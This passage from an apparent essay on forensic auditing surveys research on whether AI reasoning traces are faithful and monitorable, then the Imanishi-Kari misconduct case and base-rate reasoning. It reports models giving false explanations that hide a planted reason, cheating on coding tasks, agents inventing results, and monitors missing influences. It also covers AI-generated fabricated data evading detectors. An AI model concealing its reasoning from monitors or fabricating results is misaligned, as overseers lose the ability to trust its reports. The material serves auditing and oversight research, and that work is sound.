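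Error correction could explain some of the unchanged answers, so Saffarini also asked the models whether a damaged trace contained an error. They found one only 4.1% of the time with a hint and 1.5% without. If models seldom detect the damage, deliberate repair is probably rare. But the detection rate depends heavily on the format. It rose above 95% when the traces had numbered, templated steps, because the models could then just match pieces of text.

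Jia and Mu tried to separate the possible outcomes directly. They took traces that had led Gemma-2-9B to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted the rest and let the model continue. Another language model then sorted 21,238 continuations.

| Questions | Gemma's normal accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
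| General knowledge exam | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model depended more on its trace when the task was harder for it. This pattern looks clearer in the table than it is, because the researchers corrupted numbers in the maths problems but statements in the others. When they also corrupted numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems, the model got 64.5% of the answers wrong, so difficulty seems to be the main cause.

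Two people who labelled 500 continuations by hand agreed every time on which ones had followed the error. It is much less certain whether a continuation ignored the error or corrected it. Among the continuations that didn't follow the error, the share classified as ignoring it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the sorting instructions. An auditor can therefore count changed answers fairly reliably, but should be wary of any precise figure for "decorative" steps, meaning steps that don't affect the answer.

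### Removing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed single sentences from the written reasoning of 16 models to see whether the answer changed. On school maths problems, it changed for 4.8% of sentences with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.8% with GPT-5.4, but 87.5% with OpenAI's o4-mini and 92.5% with a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which rewards correct answers, makes their answers depend on the steps.

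There are good reasons to doubt the size of this contrast. The researchers repeated the question each time they asked for an answer, so a strong model could solve it again and ignore the sentences. When o4-mini classified film reviews as positive or negative, its sufficiency was 1.6%. Random guessing would match the original answer about half the time, so many of its replies may have been empty or unreadable. A bug in the answer-extraction software had earlier put Claude's necessity on news articles at 73%, and fixing it lowered the figure to 3.5%. For models whose developers hide the real trace, such as o4-mini, the test covers only the reasoning in the visible reply.

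Redundancy can also hide the answer's dependence on the written steps. If the steps contain two complete routes to the answer and either is sufficient, removing any single sentence leaves the other route intact, and necessity is zero. Two routes could therefore explain GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on film reviews, although Basu and Chakraborty argue that this would require about 1,000 independent routes, which they consider absurd.

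Their own results for Kimi-K2.5 fit redundancy well. The model needed written steps, since it solved 96% of the maths problems with them and only 2% when it had to answer directly, but removing a single sentence changed the answer only 1.4% of the time.

### Swapping activations instead of words

Editing a step's text leaves a visible contradiction, and the model may react to that rather than to the step's content. Activation patching avoids this. Researchers run the model on two versions of a problem, save its activations at one step in the first run, and use them to replace the activations at the same step in the second. In the pens example, the text would still show 36, but the activations at that step would come from a run where it showed 46. If the answer changed to 38, the step's content would have affected it.

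Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, did this with chains of two to six made-up facts of the form "The *r* of X is Y". For Qwen3-4B, patching a step changed the answer to the exact one predicted 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for patching a random position and 88.2% for editing the text. They conclude that text edits exaggerate how much the answer depends on the steps, especially in short, easy problems. Some of the gap between patching and editing may come from the patching itself, because even patching the original fact in the question worked only 83% of the time.

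The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used its steps less as the chains got longer, with the share falling from 68% to 30%. Jia and Mu found the reverse with Gemma. A hard task may force a model to rely on its trace, but a model too weak for the task may fail to use it.

Results also vary by type of question. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replaced activations in the trace with activations from a run without a trace, and scored the effect. The minimum score, 0, means the replacement had no more effect than replacing activations elsewhere. Two factual questions scored 0, three arithmetic problems scored between 0 and 0.125, and three logic problems scored 0, 0.37 and 0.56. The model got the highest-scoring problem wrong, so depending on the trace doesn't make an answer correct. This pilot used eight questions and a very small model, so the scores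 for each type are only suggestive.

### A reason the model didn't write

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted whole reasons into traces, a method they call Thought Injection. They wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with an item that models nearly always include. They planted a sentence in the trace telling the model to leave that item out. For the list of scientists, a plausible version of the sentence rejected Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, while an extreme version rejected him because he was human and the writer hated humans.

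Three models answered every request 100 times with no planted reason, 100 times with the plausible reason and 100 times with the extreme one, producing 45,000 responses. The researchers then asked why the item was missing.

| Model | Planted reason | Responses that still included the item | Explanations that disclosed the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
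| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without a planted reason, all three models included the item more than 99% of the time, so the planted text changed the answers. On average, about 92% of a model's explanations did not disclose the extreme reason. A typical false explanation was that the list was meant to cover a diversity of fields.

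The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues report a follow-up for all 30,000 responses with a planted reason, which would include those that had named the item and so had no omission to explain. Excluding those could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate to at most 7% for extreme reasons but to as much as 63% for plausible ones, so the finding about extreme reasons is much more reliable.

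Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the influence, and found that activation patterns associated with deception and flattery were strong during the false explanations. But a model asked why it did something writes new text, which may be a plausible guess rather than a cover-up. The trace contained the real reason in plain words and the later explanation usually didn't, so for an auditor, asking a model to explain its answer is a poor substitute for reading the trace.

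### The case for reading traces of hard tasks

Many of these failures come from questions the model could have answered without writing anything. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before each token. If a task needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write an intermediate result and use it later. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring traces becomes reliable in such cases, and that the known failures were post-hoc rationalisations of answers the model could reach without a trace.

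METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) provides the strongest evidence for this view. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated Anthropic's hint tests on two Claude models and Qwen3-235B. It found that every model could understand the original hints without writing any steps. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, the answer was the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR attached the clues to maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue.

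Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed written steps to work out the clue, METR found only three where the trace plausibly neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue. Under a stricter standard that required the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even when the clue was complex. A trace that attributes the calculation to a dream would fail the stricter standard but pass METR's. METR prefers its looser standard because an overseer mainly needs to find out what the model did.

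METR also had OpenAI's o3 judge, from only the question, the trace and the answer, whether a model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without. METR had used a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and that prompt could have made them mention the clues more. Prompting the models to hide their reasoning didn't change the result much.

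OpenAI's work supports the same practical conclusion. Baker and colleagues showed in 2025 that a monitor that reads models' traces could reliably catch them cheating on coding tasks. Guan and colleagues later defined monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's actions. This definition doesn't require the trace to be a complete account of the computation.

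### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that the tokens a model writes before its answer are a record of its reasoning. Developers usually reward a model for its final answer, so training doesn't require the earlier text to be true or relevant. That text resembles human working because the model learned from human writing, so a word like "aha" need not mark a sudden change inside the model. The researchers speculate that the tokens work more like an addition to the prompt, which makes a correct answer more likely whether or not it means anything to a reader.

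Their best evidence is an experiment in which a program could check every step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm had explored it, and the correct path. For other models, the researchers shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record from a different maze.

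On one type of maze, models trained without search records solved 10.0% of the tests, models trained on correct records solved 79.9%, and models trained on shuffled records solved 83.3%, although none of the last group's traces was valid. On a more cave-like type, models trained on shuffled records solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained on correct ones. Accuracy fell when the training set mixed correct and shuffled records, which suggests that the models benefited from a consistent pattern rather than from correct steps.

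Training on correct records didn't guarantee that the model would produce valid traces either. On the longest mazes in one test, only 51.8% of the correct solutions followed a valid trace. Further training that rewarded correct paths raised accuracy on the cave-like mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, while trace validity fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

If this is how large models work too, readable traces may do harm. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a study in which showing people a trace made them more likely to accept wrong answers. They want users to check the answer and ignore how convincing the trace looks. They don't rule out that a trace can be interpretable, but they think nobody should count on it. Their argument excludes commands to outside tools because these have a meaning outside the model, so it doesn't affect agent logs.

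### Where the two views conflict

METR treats a trace as a scratchpad and agrees that it isn't a faithful narrative. Both sides also agree that writing tokens helps models get answers right. They disagree about whether an outsider can trust that the words in the scratchpad have their ordinary meaning.

The patching experiment supports METR here. When the activations for one made-up name replaced those for another, the answer usually changed to the one the new name implied, so the content of the step must have mattered. The planted sentence about Einstein likewise removed Einstein from the list, not some other scientist. But both experiments made the content unusually explicit, since the first used steps in a set format and the second used a direct order.

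The maze experiment shows that a correct answer doesn't guarantee a valid trace, and that traces can improve a model's performance without describing the problem. But it tests what a model needs during training, not whether a finished model's answer depends on its trace. A model trained only on mazes also hasn't learned from meaningful words, unlike one first trained on a huge collection of human text. This difference can't fully explain the results, because Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar ones when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model.

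Neither side's evidence supports a general conclusion about reasoning traces. METR's results give good reason to expect a long, necessary calculation to leave visible signs in the trace, but not to assume that the explanation around it is true.

### A necessary trace with a missing cause

Even a trace that the model needs can leave out something that influenced the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with difficult medical diagnoses. They counted a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the diagnosis without one. They then compared how often the model gave it with a detail such as the patient's sex ($p_{\text{with}}$) and without that detail ($p_{\text{without}}$). The smallest share of those diagnoses that the detail must have influenced is

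$$R = \frac{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}}.$$

If the model reached the right diagnosis 50% of the time when told the patient's sex and 40% of the time when not told, $R$ would be 20%. If fewer than 20% of the traces for the correct diagnoses made with that information cited the patient's sex as a factor, some traces omitted a factor that influenced the diagnosis.

In the experiment, the model could reach some correct diagnoses only by writing out a reasoning trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these diagnoses, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%, but the traces almost never mentioned either influence. Since the model needed the traces to reach these diagnoses, they can't have been rationalisations of answers it already had.

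This is because a model may need its trace for one part of a task but not another. It might have to write out a conversion of laboratory values, then account for the patient's age in a single unwritten step. A detail can also influence many steps slightly. In METR's hardest tests, the clue itself took several steps to work out, which made it much harder to hide. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to be reliable when an influence needs many consecutive steps of its own, but they haven't tested this.

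In the example of the fitted explanation, the agent can easily use the colleague's note without writing about it, because reading "0.6" requires no reasoning. If an auditor changed the paragraph about false alarms to recommend 0.7, the agent might well run the filter at 0.7. The paragraph would then pass a test of dependence, even though it never mentioned the note.

An auditor would have to compare many runs with and without the note to detect its influence. If the agent chose 0.6 in 90% of runs with the note and 15% without it, the note would account for at least five-sixths of the 0.6 choices in the runs that included it. The auditor still couldn't tell which of those choices the note caused, and wouldn't think to delete the note without already suspecting it.

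## How much an anomaly proves

Most forensic tests end with an anomaly, something that looks out of place in an honest record, such as a surplus of sevens or a score that appears in no log. How much the anomaly proves depends on how often honest records contain the same thing, which investigators seldom know. The US government's case against the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari in the 1990s rested almost entirely on anomalies, and it failed largely because nobody could say what an honest version of her notebook would have looked like.

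### A notebook made of loose pages

In April 1986 the journal *Cell* published a paper by Imanishi-Kari, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and four colleagues. They had put an antibody gene from one strain of mouse into mice of another strain. Many of the antibodies that these mice then made from their own genes unexpectedly resembled the product of the new gene. Imanishi-Kari, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was mainly responsible for the antibody tests.

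The next month Margot O'Toole, a postdoctoral researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, found 17 notebook pages that seemed to contradict the paper. Scientists at two universities and then an NIH panel reviewed her concerns and found mistakes but no misconduct. A congressional subcommittee asked the US Secret Service, whose document examiners also work on counterfeit money, to study the notebooks. In October 1994 the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) charged Imanishi-Kari with deliberate fabrication and falsification and proposed to bar her from federal funding for ten years.

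She appealed to ORI's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS). Two members of its Departmental Appeals Board and an independent scientist, Julius Youngner, heard the appeal (HHS, *Departmental Appeals Board Rules on Misconduct Case*, 1996). They held a six-week hearing and went through more than 70 original notebooks. They ruled in *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996) that ORI had not proved any of its charges by a preponderance of the evidence, which would have required showing that misconduct was more likely than not.

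Most of the disputed records came from a gamma counter, a machine that measures the radioactivity of samples and prints the counts on paper tape. Imanishi-Kari pasted strips of the tape onto pages or copied the numbers by hand. ORI accepted that the disputed data, if they existed, were enough to support the paper, so the central question was whether and when anyone had made the measurements.

Imanishi-Kari didn't fill in her notebook day by day, as the Secret Service examiners expected. She left tapes loose or in folders, sorted them months later, and estimated many of the dates. Baltimore testified that some tapes were turning yellow on her window sill. She put the pages into a binder only when a lawyer advised it, before giving them to investigators in 1988. A page she wrote in 1986 could therefore hold counts from 1984, so the age of a page was poor evidence of the age of its data.

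The examiners also needed to know what a normal laboratory notebook looked like, so they obtained 26 from other MIT researchers. Some were bound and in date order, while others were folders of loose paper with a few scribbled notes. The examiners excluded one notebook from Imanishi-Kari's laboratory from the comparison because it had some of the same oddities as the disputed one. As the panel pointed out, excluding such notebooks makes their features abnormal by definition. The examiners tested only six notebooks for impressions left by writing on other pages, so they couldn't say how often honest notebooks would have failed that test.

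| What the examiners found | What ORI had to assume | Why the panel was not persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Greenish tape on pages dated 1985, when no other notebook had any dated after January 1984 | The surviving notebooks held nearly all the tapes | Researchers took notebooks with them when they left, and many threw tapes away |
| Those tapes matched others from 1981–82 in typeface and ink | The same printer made both | Several printers had near-identical type, and many ribbons had the same ink |
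| They didn't match tapes from nearby dates | The same printer made both, and the dates were exact | Staff swapped broken printers without keeping records, and her dates were estimates |
| Pages dated two years apart had the same kind of pad paper and pen ink | She used one pad and one pen | Laboratories buy pads and pens in bulk |
| Writing on a page dated 1986 had left dents in one dated 1984 | Both pages were still on the pad, with the 1986 page on top | She could have stacked loose pages, or folded a blank page over a finished one |

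Tests of ink and paper can rule out a common source more easily than they can establish one, because two pens from the same box can contain identical ink. Most of ORI's tape evidence depended on a shared printer, which ORI never established.

### Counts copied by hand

ORI's statistical case centred on nine pages of results that Imanishi-Kari dated June 1985. One column was pasted tape, and she had written the other three by hand. James Mosimann, a statistician working for ORI, tested whether the last digits of the handwritten counts were uniformly distributed. He found that 1, 3, 7 and 8 appeared too often and concluded that she had made the numbers up.

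This inference holds only if she copied each count exactly, apart from rounding it to the nearest ten. The panel saw no reason why she would have. She needed to know only whether a count was high or low, and another table, for which the tape survived, showed that she rounded irregularly. Other researchers in the laboratory also wrote down rough values. Uneven digits are a sign that a person has handled the numbers, but nobody disputed that here, because the column was handwritten.

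The test itself also had problems. Because so many counts ended in zero, Mosimann used the last digit that wasn't a zero, unless it was also the first digit. In a count of 27,000, he would have tested the 7, which stands for thousands and is hardly noise. Most of his comparison data came from printed tapes, which he rounded by computer in a way that didn't match how she rounded. One of those tapes failed the test too, although nobody doubted that a real counter had printed it.

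Mosimann's other main test concerned low counts (under 600). If a counter measures one radioactive sample repeatedly, the results follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Counts that average 400 typically vary by about √400, or 20. Imanishi-Kari's low counts came from many different samples, each measured once. ORI assumed that such counts would follow a mixture of up to nine Poisson distributions, but hers didn't.

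Mosimann knew of no study that had tested this assumption. He stopped at nine because of his computer's limits. Two of the six unquestioned datasets also failed at first and passed only when he used simulations. The statistician Terence Speed, who testified for Imanishi-Kari without payment, showed that one of the suspect datasets would pass if Mosimann grouped the counts in thirties instead of tens. Even ORI's second statistician, Austin Barron, said he would not infer fabrication from the statistics alone.

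### Fifteen positives in a row

ORI also challenged an experiment dated early 1985, in which Imanishi-Kari tested fused mouse cells for an antibody. She recorded positive results in 138 of 260 numbered wells, the small containers holding the cells. The last 15 wells were all positive, which ORI calculated would happen less than once in 10,000 times if the positives were scattered at random. Neighbouring counts also seemed to rise and fall in a regular cycle.

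The cells need not have been scattered at random. Philippa Marrack, an immunologist who had done dozens of such experiments, explained that fused cells tend to clump. In an unquestioned experiment by Moema Reis, a co-author of the paper, 15 of the last 18 wells were positive, which was also very unlikely under ORI's assumption. One of Imanishi-Kari's 15 results was clearly negative on the tape, leaving a run of 10. As for the cycle, notes on the pages indicated that she was retesting wells that had already come out positive, and she had never claimed to have put them in random order.

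One strip of green tape from this experiment had a different ink from the rest, yet its cut edge exactly fitted the edge of a neighbouring strip, so the ink had apparently changed partway along a single tape. The panel called this puzzling but doubted that it pointed to fraud, because the results in question had never appeared in the paper. ORI theorised that Imanishi-Kari had invented them to make a related set of control results look more convincing.

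### Not proved

The panel thought that many of the disputed data were too odd for anyone to have invented. One cell line scored 7,300 on a test for a particular variety of antibody, but only 310, a negative result, on a test that should have detected every variety. A forger trying to rescue the paper would have no reason to write that down. This argument is weaker than the panel's criticism of the tests, since forgers can be careless. Schön, for example, gained nothing by giving different experiments identical noise, and ORI suggested that Imanishi-Kari had been working in haste.

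Ehrlich criticized the ruling in *Imanishi-Kari's Appeal*, a letter to the magazine The Scientist, objecting that the panel couldn't deny there was a great deal wrong with the paper, yet classed all of it as mere error. The panel had used the paper's many pointless mistakes as a reason to doubt that the convenient ones were deliberate. That is reasonable up to a point, but a careless author can also cheat. Discover's *Busting the Busters* took the opposite view from Ehrlich and concluded that ORI's investigators were bad at their job.

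A charge that investigators fail to prove may still be true. The panel acknowledged that no hearing could completely rule out improper conduct, and that it couldn't exclude that Imanishi-Kari had made some changes to the notebook in 1988. But it found that none of the charges had been proved. The Embassy of Good Science's *Baltimore Case*, a summary for teaching research ethics, still refers to "fabricated data", which goes further than the ruling.

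### From a flag to a probability

The Imanishi-Kari case lacked a false positive rate, the share of honest notebooks that the same tests would have flagged. ORI offered to show that similar statistics had featured in cases where scientists later confessed, but the panel excluded that evidence as irrelevant. Confessed cases can help show how often the tests catch fraud, but not how often they flag honest work.

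An auditor who does know both rates can work out what a flag means. Let $b$ be the base rate, $d$ the share of fabricated records that the test detects, and $f$ its false positive rate. Of all records, a share $bd$ are fabricated and flagged, and a share $(1-b)f$ are honest and flagged. The chance that a flagged record is fabricated is therefore

$$P(\text{fabricated} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}.$$

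With access to logs and code, Luo and colleagues' AI auditor detected 78.3% of faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones. The table shows the probability that a flagged project is faulty at three hypothetical base rates.

| Base rate | Fabricated and flagged, per 10,000 | Honest and flagged, per 10,000 | Chance that a flagged record is fabricated | Chance that an unflagged record is fabricated |
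|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 63 | 2,976 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 8.0% | 626 | 2,760 | 18% | 3% |
| 62.8% | 4,917 | 1,116 | 82% | 34% |

How much a flag or a pass proves depends heavily on whose work the auditor is checking. At the lowest base rate of fabrication, 98% of the flagged records would be honest, while at the highest, about a third of the records that passed would be fabricated.

With this auditor, a flag makes fabrication more likely than not only if the base rate is above about 28%. The rate among people accused of misconduct may be close to that. According to The Scientist's *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds*, about 70% of the cases that reached ORI in the 1990s ended with the accused cleared. If the other 30% were all guilty and no guilty person was cleared, a flag from this auditor, which wrongly flags three in ten honest people, would raise the chance of guilt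 from 30% to 53%, just enough to meet the standard of proof.

A base rate alone can also put the probability of cheating above 50%. If a model cheats in 62.8% of its runs, then before anyone has looked at a particular run, it is more likely than not to involve cheating. Few people would accept that as a finding about the run. An investigator needs evidence from that run's record, and the base rate is more useful for deciding how strong the evidence has to be.

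A number that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker leaves uncertified is weaker evidence still, since most such numbers in their held-out papers were traceable.

### Adding up weak evidence

Larry Stewart, one of the Secret Service examiners, agreed that no single test of the notebook would have convinced him. He relied on the tests all pointing to the same conclusion. The panel replied that a series of insignificant results doesn't necessarily add up to a significant one. Each side was partly right, because how much the results prove together depends on whether the tests are independent.

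It is easiest to combine evidence using odds. A base rate of 0.8% means odds of 8 to 992, or 1 to 124, that a record is fabricated. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it in a fabricated record divided by the probability of seeing it in an honest one. A flag from the AI auditor has a ratio of 78.3/30, or 2.61. For independent pieces of evidence,

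$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{d_1}{f_1} \times \frac{d_2}{f_2} \times \cdots$$

Weak evidence can add up to a strong case. Five independent flags of this strength would raise the chance of fabrication from 0.8% to 49%, and a sixth would raise it to 72%. But an oddity that is equally common in honest and fabricated notebooks has a ratio of 1, and even a hundred of those would not change the odds. The panel suspected that many of the crossings-out and late corrections in Imanishi-Kari's notebook were of this kind.

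Multiplying the ratios is wrong if the tests share an assumption. Suppose that several tests each flag 5% of honest notebooks whose owners copied their counts exactly, and are independent for those notebooks. Suppose also that 20% of honest scientists round their numbers casually, which sets off every test. The chance that $k$ tests all flag an honest notebook is then

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.05^k.$$

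For two tests, the figure is 20.2%. An investigator who assumed exact copying would calculate 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. More tests can't bring the real figure below 20%, because they all give the wrong result for the same scientists.

ORI's statistics had this weakness. After the Poisson test, Mosimann tried a related distribution, the negative binomial, and then a "spikiness index" he had invented to measure how jagged a graph of the counts looked. The panel found that these tests were not independent. His digit test used different mathematics, but it also relied on Imanishi-Kari having copied the counts accurately. Similarly, the typeface and ink matches in the document evidence depended on a shared printer.

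ORI had a better argument for convergence. If Imanishi-Kari had fabricated both experiments from old tapes, that would explain both the green paper and the matching inks, whereas an innocent explanation required someone to have swapped printers or ribbons at the right moments. The panel answered that fabrication required coincidences too, since she would have had to pick, from years of accumulated tapes, a set in a colour the laboratory had supposedly stopped using. The likelihood ratio depends on both probabilities, so an anomaly that is unlikely in honest work proves little if it is just as unlikely in fabricated work.

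An auditor checking an AI agent's report can look for evidence with separate origins. For the spam filter, a protected log might contain no command that runs it, and the computer storing the test messages might have its own record that nobody opened them. The two records are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. A language model's summary of the log would repeat any gap in the log and add no independent support.

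### When the records are gone

The same reasoning applies to missing records. If a laboratory deletes every agent's log after 30 days, logs will be missing equally often for invented and genuine runs, so a missing log isn't evidence either way. It becomes evidence when someone had a reason to keep the log but got rid of it.

The panel took roughly this view in 1996. It drew no conclusion from Imanishi-Kari's missing tapes, because ORI hadn't shown that the rules of the time required her to keep them. It also didn't hold her failure to explain every oddity against her, since an innocent person may not remember which printer she used five years earlier.

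Part 93, the current US regulation, keeps the same standard of proof and puts the burden on the institution or HHS. Knowingly destroying records after learning of an allegation counts as evidence of misconduct, as does refusing to hand them over, but simply losing them does not. The accused must prove a defence of honest error by the same standard.

An older allegation, against the Argentine chemist Ariel Fernández, shows how hard it can be to judge missing evidence. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers withdrawn papers, reports that the case began at Rice University in Texas in 2009. According to the case summary, the graduate student Abhinav Tiwari was revising a manuscript with Fernández when he moved an image in a figure and found a different one underneath that didn't support the paper's hypothesis. Tiwari then found that many other images came from published articles about unrelated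 experiments.

This evidence needs fewer assumptions than a digit test. Someone could paste in one wrong picture by accident, but accident is a poor explanation when many of the pictures come from other people's experiments. Fernández denies misconduct and says Tiwari fabricated information and helped the university frame him.

The evidence about who did the experiments was much less complete. Rice's investigators found that Fernández gave contradictory accounts, sometimes saying he had made a key compound and later attributing the work to people at the drug company Eli Lilly. He gave the investigators names at Lilly but threatened to sue for defamation if they told those people about the investigation, so the investigators contacted nobody there. A former Lilly executive later stated that he had arranged collaborations between Fernández and the company's scientists. Because the investigators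 never asked Lilly, the lack of confirmation from the company is weak evidence that the experiments didn't take place.

In May 2025 an administrative law judge, Margaret Brakebusch, decided without a hearing that undisputed facts established misconduct, and she recommended that HHS uphold a 15-year ban on federal funding. She gave Fernández's continued denials as one reason for a long ban, because she took them as a sign that he was untrustworthy. A denial would be almost worthless as evidence of guilt, because innocent people deny accusations too. Nearly a year after the recommendation, ORI had not acted on it.

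### A false record and a guilty author

The Secret Service's tests could sometimes suggest when Imanishi-Kari had written something, but not why. John Hargett, the chief examiner, testified that some pages had been "manufactured", but then agreed that the word could describe a page on which a scientist had assembled older data. He said falsification and fabrication were not his terms. A correction made months later in a different ink may be more accurate than the original entry.

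One table in the *Cell* paper shows how much can depend on motive. It reported that none of 244 cell lines from normal mice had tested positive for both of two properties, although nobody had tested any of them for the second. ORI called this clearly false, and too explicit to be a slip. The panel noted that 243 of the lines had tested negative for the first property, so they couldn't have been positive for both. For the remaining line, the table gave the result of a test that nobody had done. Imanishi-Kari said the entry should have read "not applicable", and the panel accepted that it was an error.

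If fabrication means reporting a result that never existed, whatever the author's motive, then the entry for that one cell line was a fabrication. Some would conclude that the definition should require intent, for AI as well as for people. The word sounds like an accusation, and applying it to every false result groups invented data with wrong formulas and careless labels. If a model invents data only because it treats a gap as something to fill, as Yang and colleagues suggest, a developer who mistakes this for deception may also try to fix the wrong thing.

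Intent is very hard to establish for a model. An investigator can question a scientist and check the answers against what colleagues remember, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour may also be made up. If fabrication required proof of intent, auditors might never be able to apply the word to an AI system's output, even if the system had invented many sensor readings. Those readings would mislead an engineer who relied on them whether or not the system intended to deceive.

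When Yang and colleagues removed the order to finish at all costs, agents were much less likely to leave synthetic data undisclosed. This suggests a cause that developers can change, but it doesn't show whether the agents meant to deceive anyone. If a model concealed invented data only when it had evidence that nobody would check, that would look more like deception, though it still wouldn't establish the model's intent.

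The better solution is to use "fabrication" to describe the record and to decide separately whether anyone is to blame. NIH had already done something similar with the *Cell* paper, when it required corrections without finding that anyone had committed misconduct. Handling the two together can be slow. In the Fernández case, ORI planned to tell journals that 11 papers needed retraction or correction as part of the same proceeding as his ban, which reached that stage 12 years after Rice sent in its report.

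An intact log is enough to establish that nobody measured the 84.7% reported for the invented spam filter run. Deciding whether an employee was reckless to publish the figure takes other evidence, such as whether they had opened the log and what they had told the agent to do if the data were missing. The company can withdraw the figure before deciding whether the employee was reckless.

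## Authors who adapt to the test

A test's detection rate depends on whose fabrications it is measured on. Huang and colleagues' detector of invented results tables caught 93% of GPT-4o's papers but 22% of GPT-5.2's, with a false positive rate of about 5%. For GPT-4o, a flag multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 19 (93/5), and a pass multiplied them by 0.07 (7/95). For GPT-5.2, the multipliers were 4.4 and 0.82, so a flag was still some evidence of fabrication, but a pass was almost no evidence against it.

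This drop happened without anyone trying to beat the detector, which came out after GPT-5.2. Authors who adapt to a test, on purpose or through training, could reduce its detection rate further.

### People who know what the auditor will check

The GRIM test for impossible averages is public, so a forger can run it on invented numbers before submitting them. The people who still fail are mostly those who never heard of the test or didn't bother to check. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' detector did better on tables generated from a simple prompt than on tables from a fuller system for generating papers.

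Little direct evidence shows that human forgers have changed their habits because of a published test, partly because forgers who adapted successfully don't appear in the case files. The retracted psychology papers in Crone's sample did well on GRIM, but that isn't a sign of adaptation, because many were by Stapel, whose fraud came to light in 2011, years before the test existed. A forger who invents raw data and uses software to calculate the averages will pass GRIM without trying to.

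The evidence is a little better on demands for raw data. When the journal *Anaesthesia* started to ask routinely for patient-level spreadsheets, authors sent them, and Carlisle judged that more than 40% contained false data of some kind. The requests evidently didn't stop people from submitting bad data. In the dispute over Dias's superconductor, critics argue that someone built the "raw" voltages from the published curve. Adaptation would mean inventing data in response to a request, and neither example shows whether anyone did that. *Open Science at the generative AI turn* warns that it could become routine, because paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made papers) can now easily supply a fabricated dataset with each paper.

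### A cheaper dataset

Fabricating a data row for every patient used to take skill and patience. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent surgical records so that researchers could share data without exposing patients. The model produced realistic records from a prompt alone. When they gave it summary statistics from a real database, its records came close to the real ones.

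*Evaluating a Large Language Model's Ability to Synthesize a Health Science Master's Thesis* describes how researchers used ChatGPT to write example theses in a single work session. They thought the theses would pass at their own university. Qualitative data were particularly easy to invent. A numerical dataset took a few more prompts, and several of its variables still had distributions that would look unrealistic to a careful reader.

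Physics data can be even easier to fake. According to *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI* (2026), a model doesn't need many real examples, because it can calculate plausible measurements from a few textbook equations. Papers in this field typically show 5 to 10 datasets chosen from hundreds or thousands, so a forger needs to invent only a few. Forgery would take much more work if an auditor asked for every dataset, including the failed measurements.

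Experts can't reliably identify AI-generated images by eye either. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* describes a blind survey in which 250 scientists looked at real and AI-generated microscope images. Expert accuracy was between 40% and 51%, no better than guessing.

In 2023 Matthias Wjst, the scientist behind the blog Science Surf, called press coverage of GPT-4's fake clinical trial misleading and argued that a credible dataset was much harder to make. He later worked with Taloni and Coco on the study in which detailed instructions removed most of the flaws from GPT-4o's datasets. The study shows how quickly a known test can lose its value, but it doesn't show that the datasets would have passed a test the instructions didn't cover. Some of the refined datasets still had suspicious distributions or other flaws.

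*Scientific slop*, an opinion article from October 2026, argues that forensic investigators are in an arms race they are bound to lose. Plausible data are easy to generate, whereas checking them is slow and often requires raw files, instruments or biological samples. The argument is probably right for an auditor who has only the dataset, but it is less convincing for one who can also get evidence that the forger didn't make.

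### What different evidence costs to fake

| Evidence | What a forger needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible last digits | A random number generator | Almost nothing |
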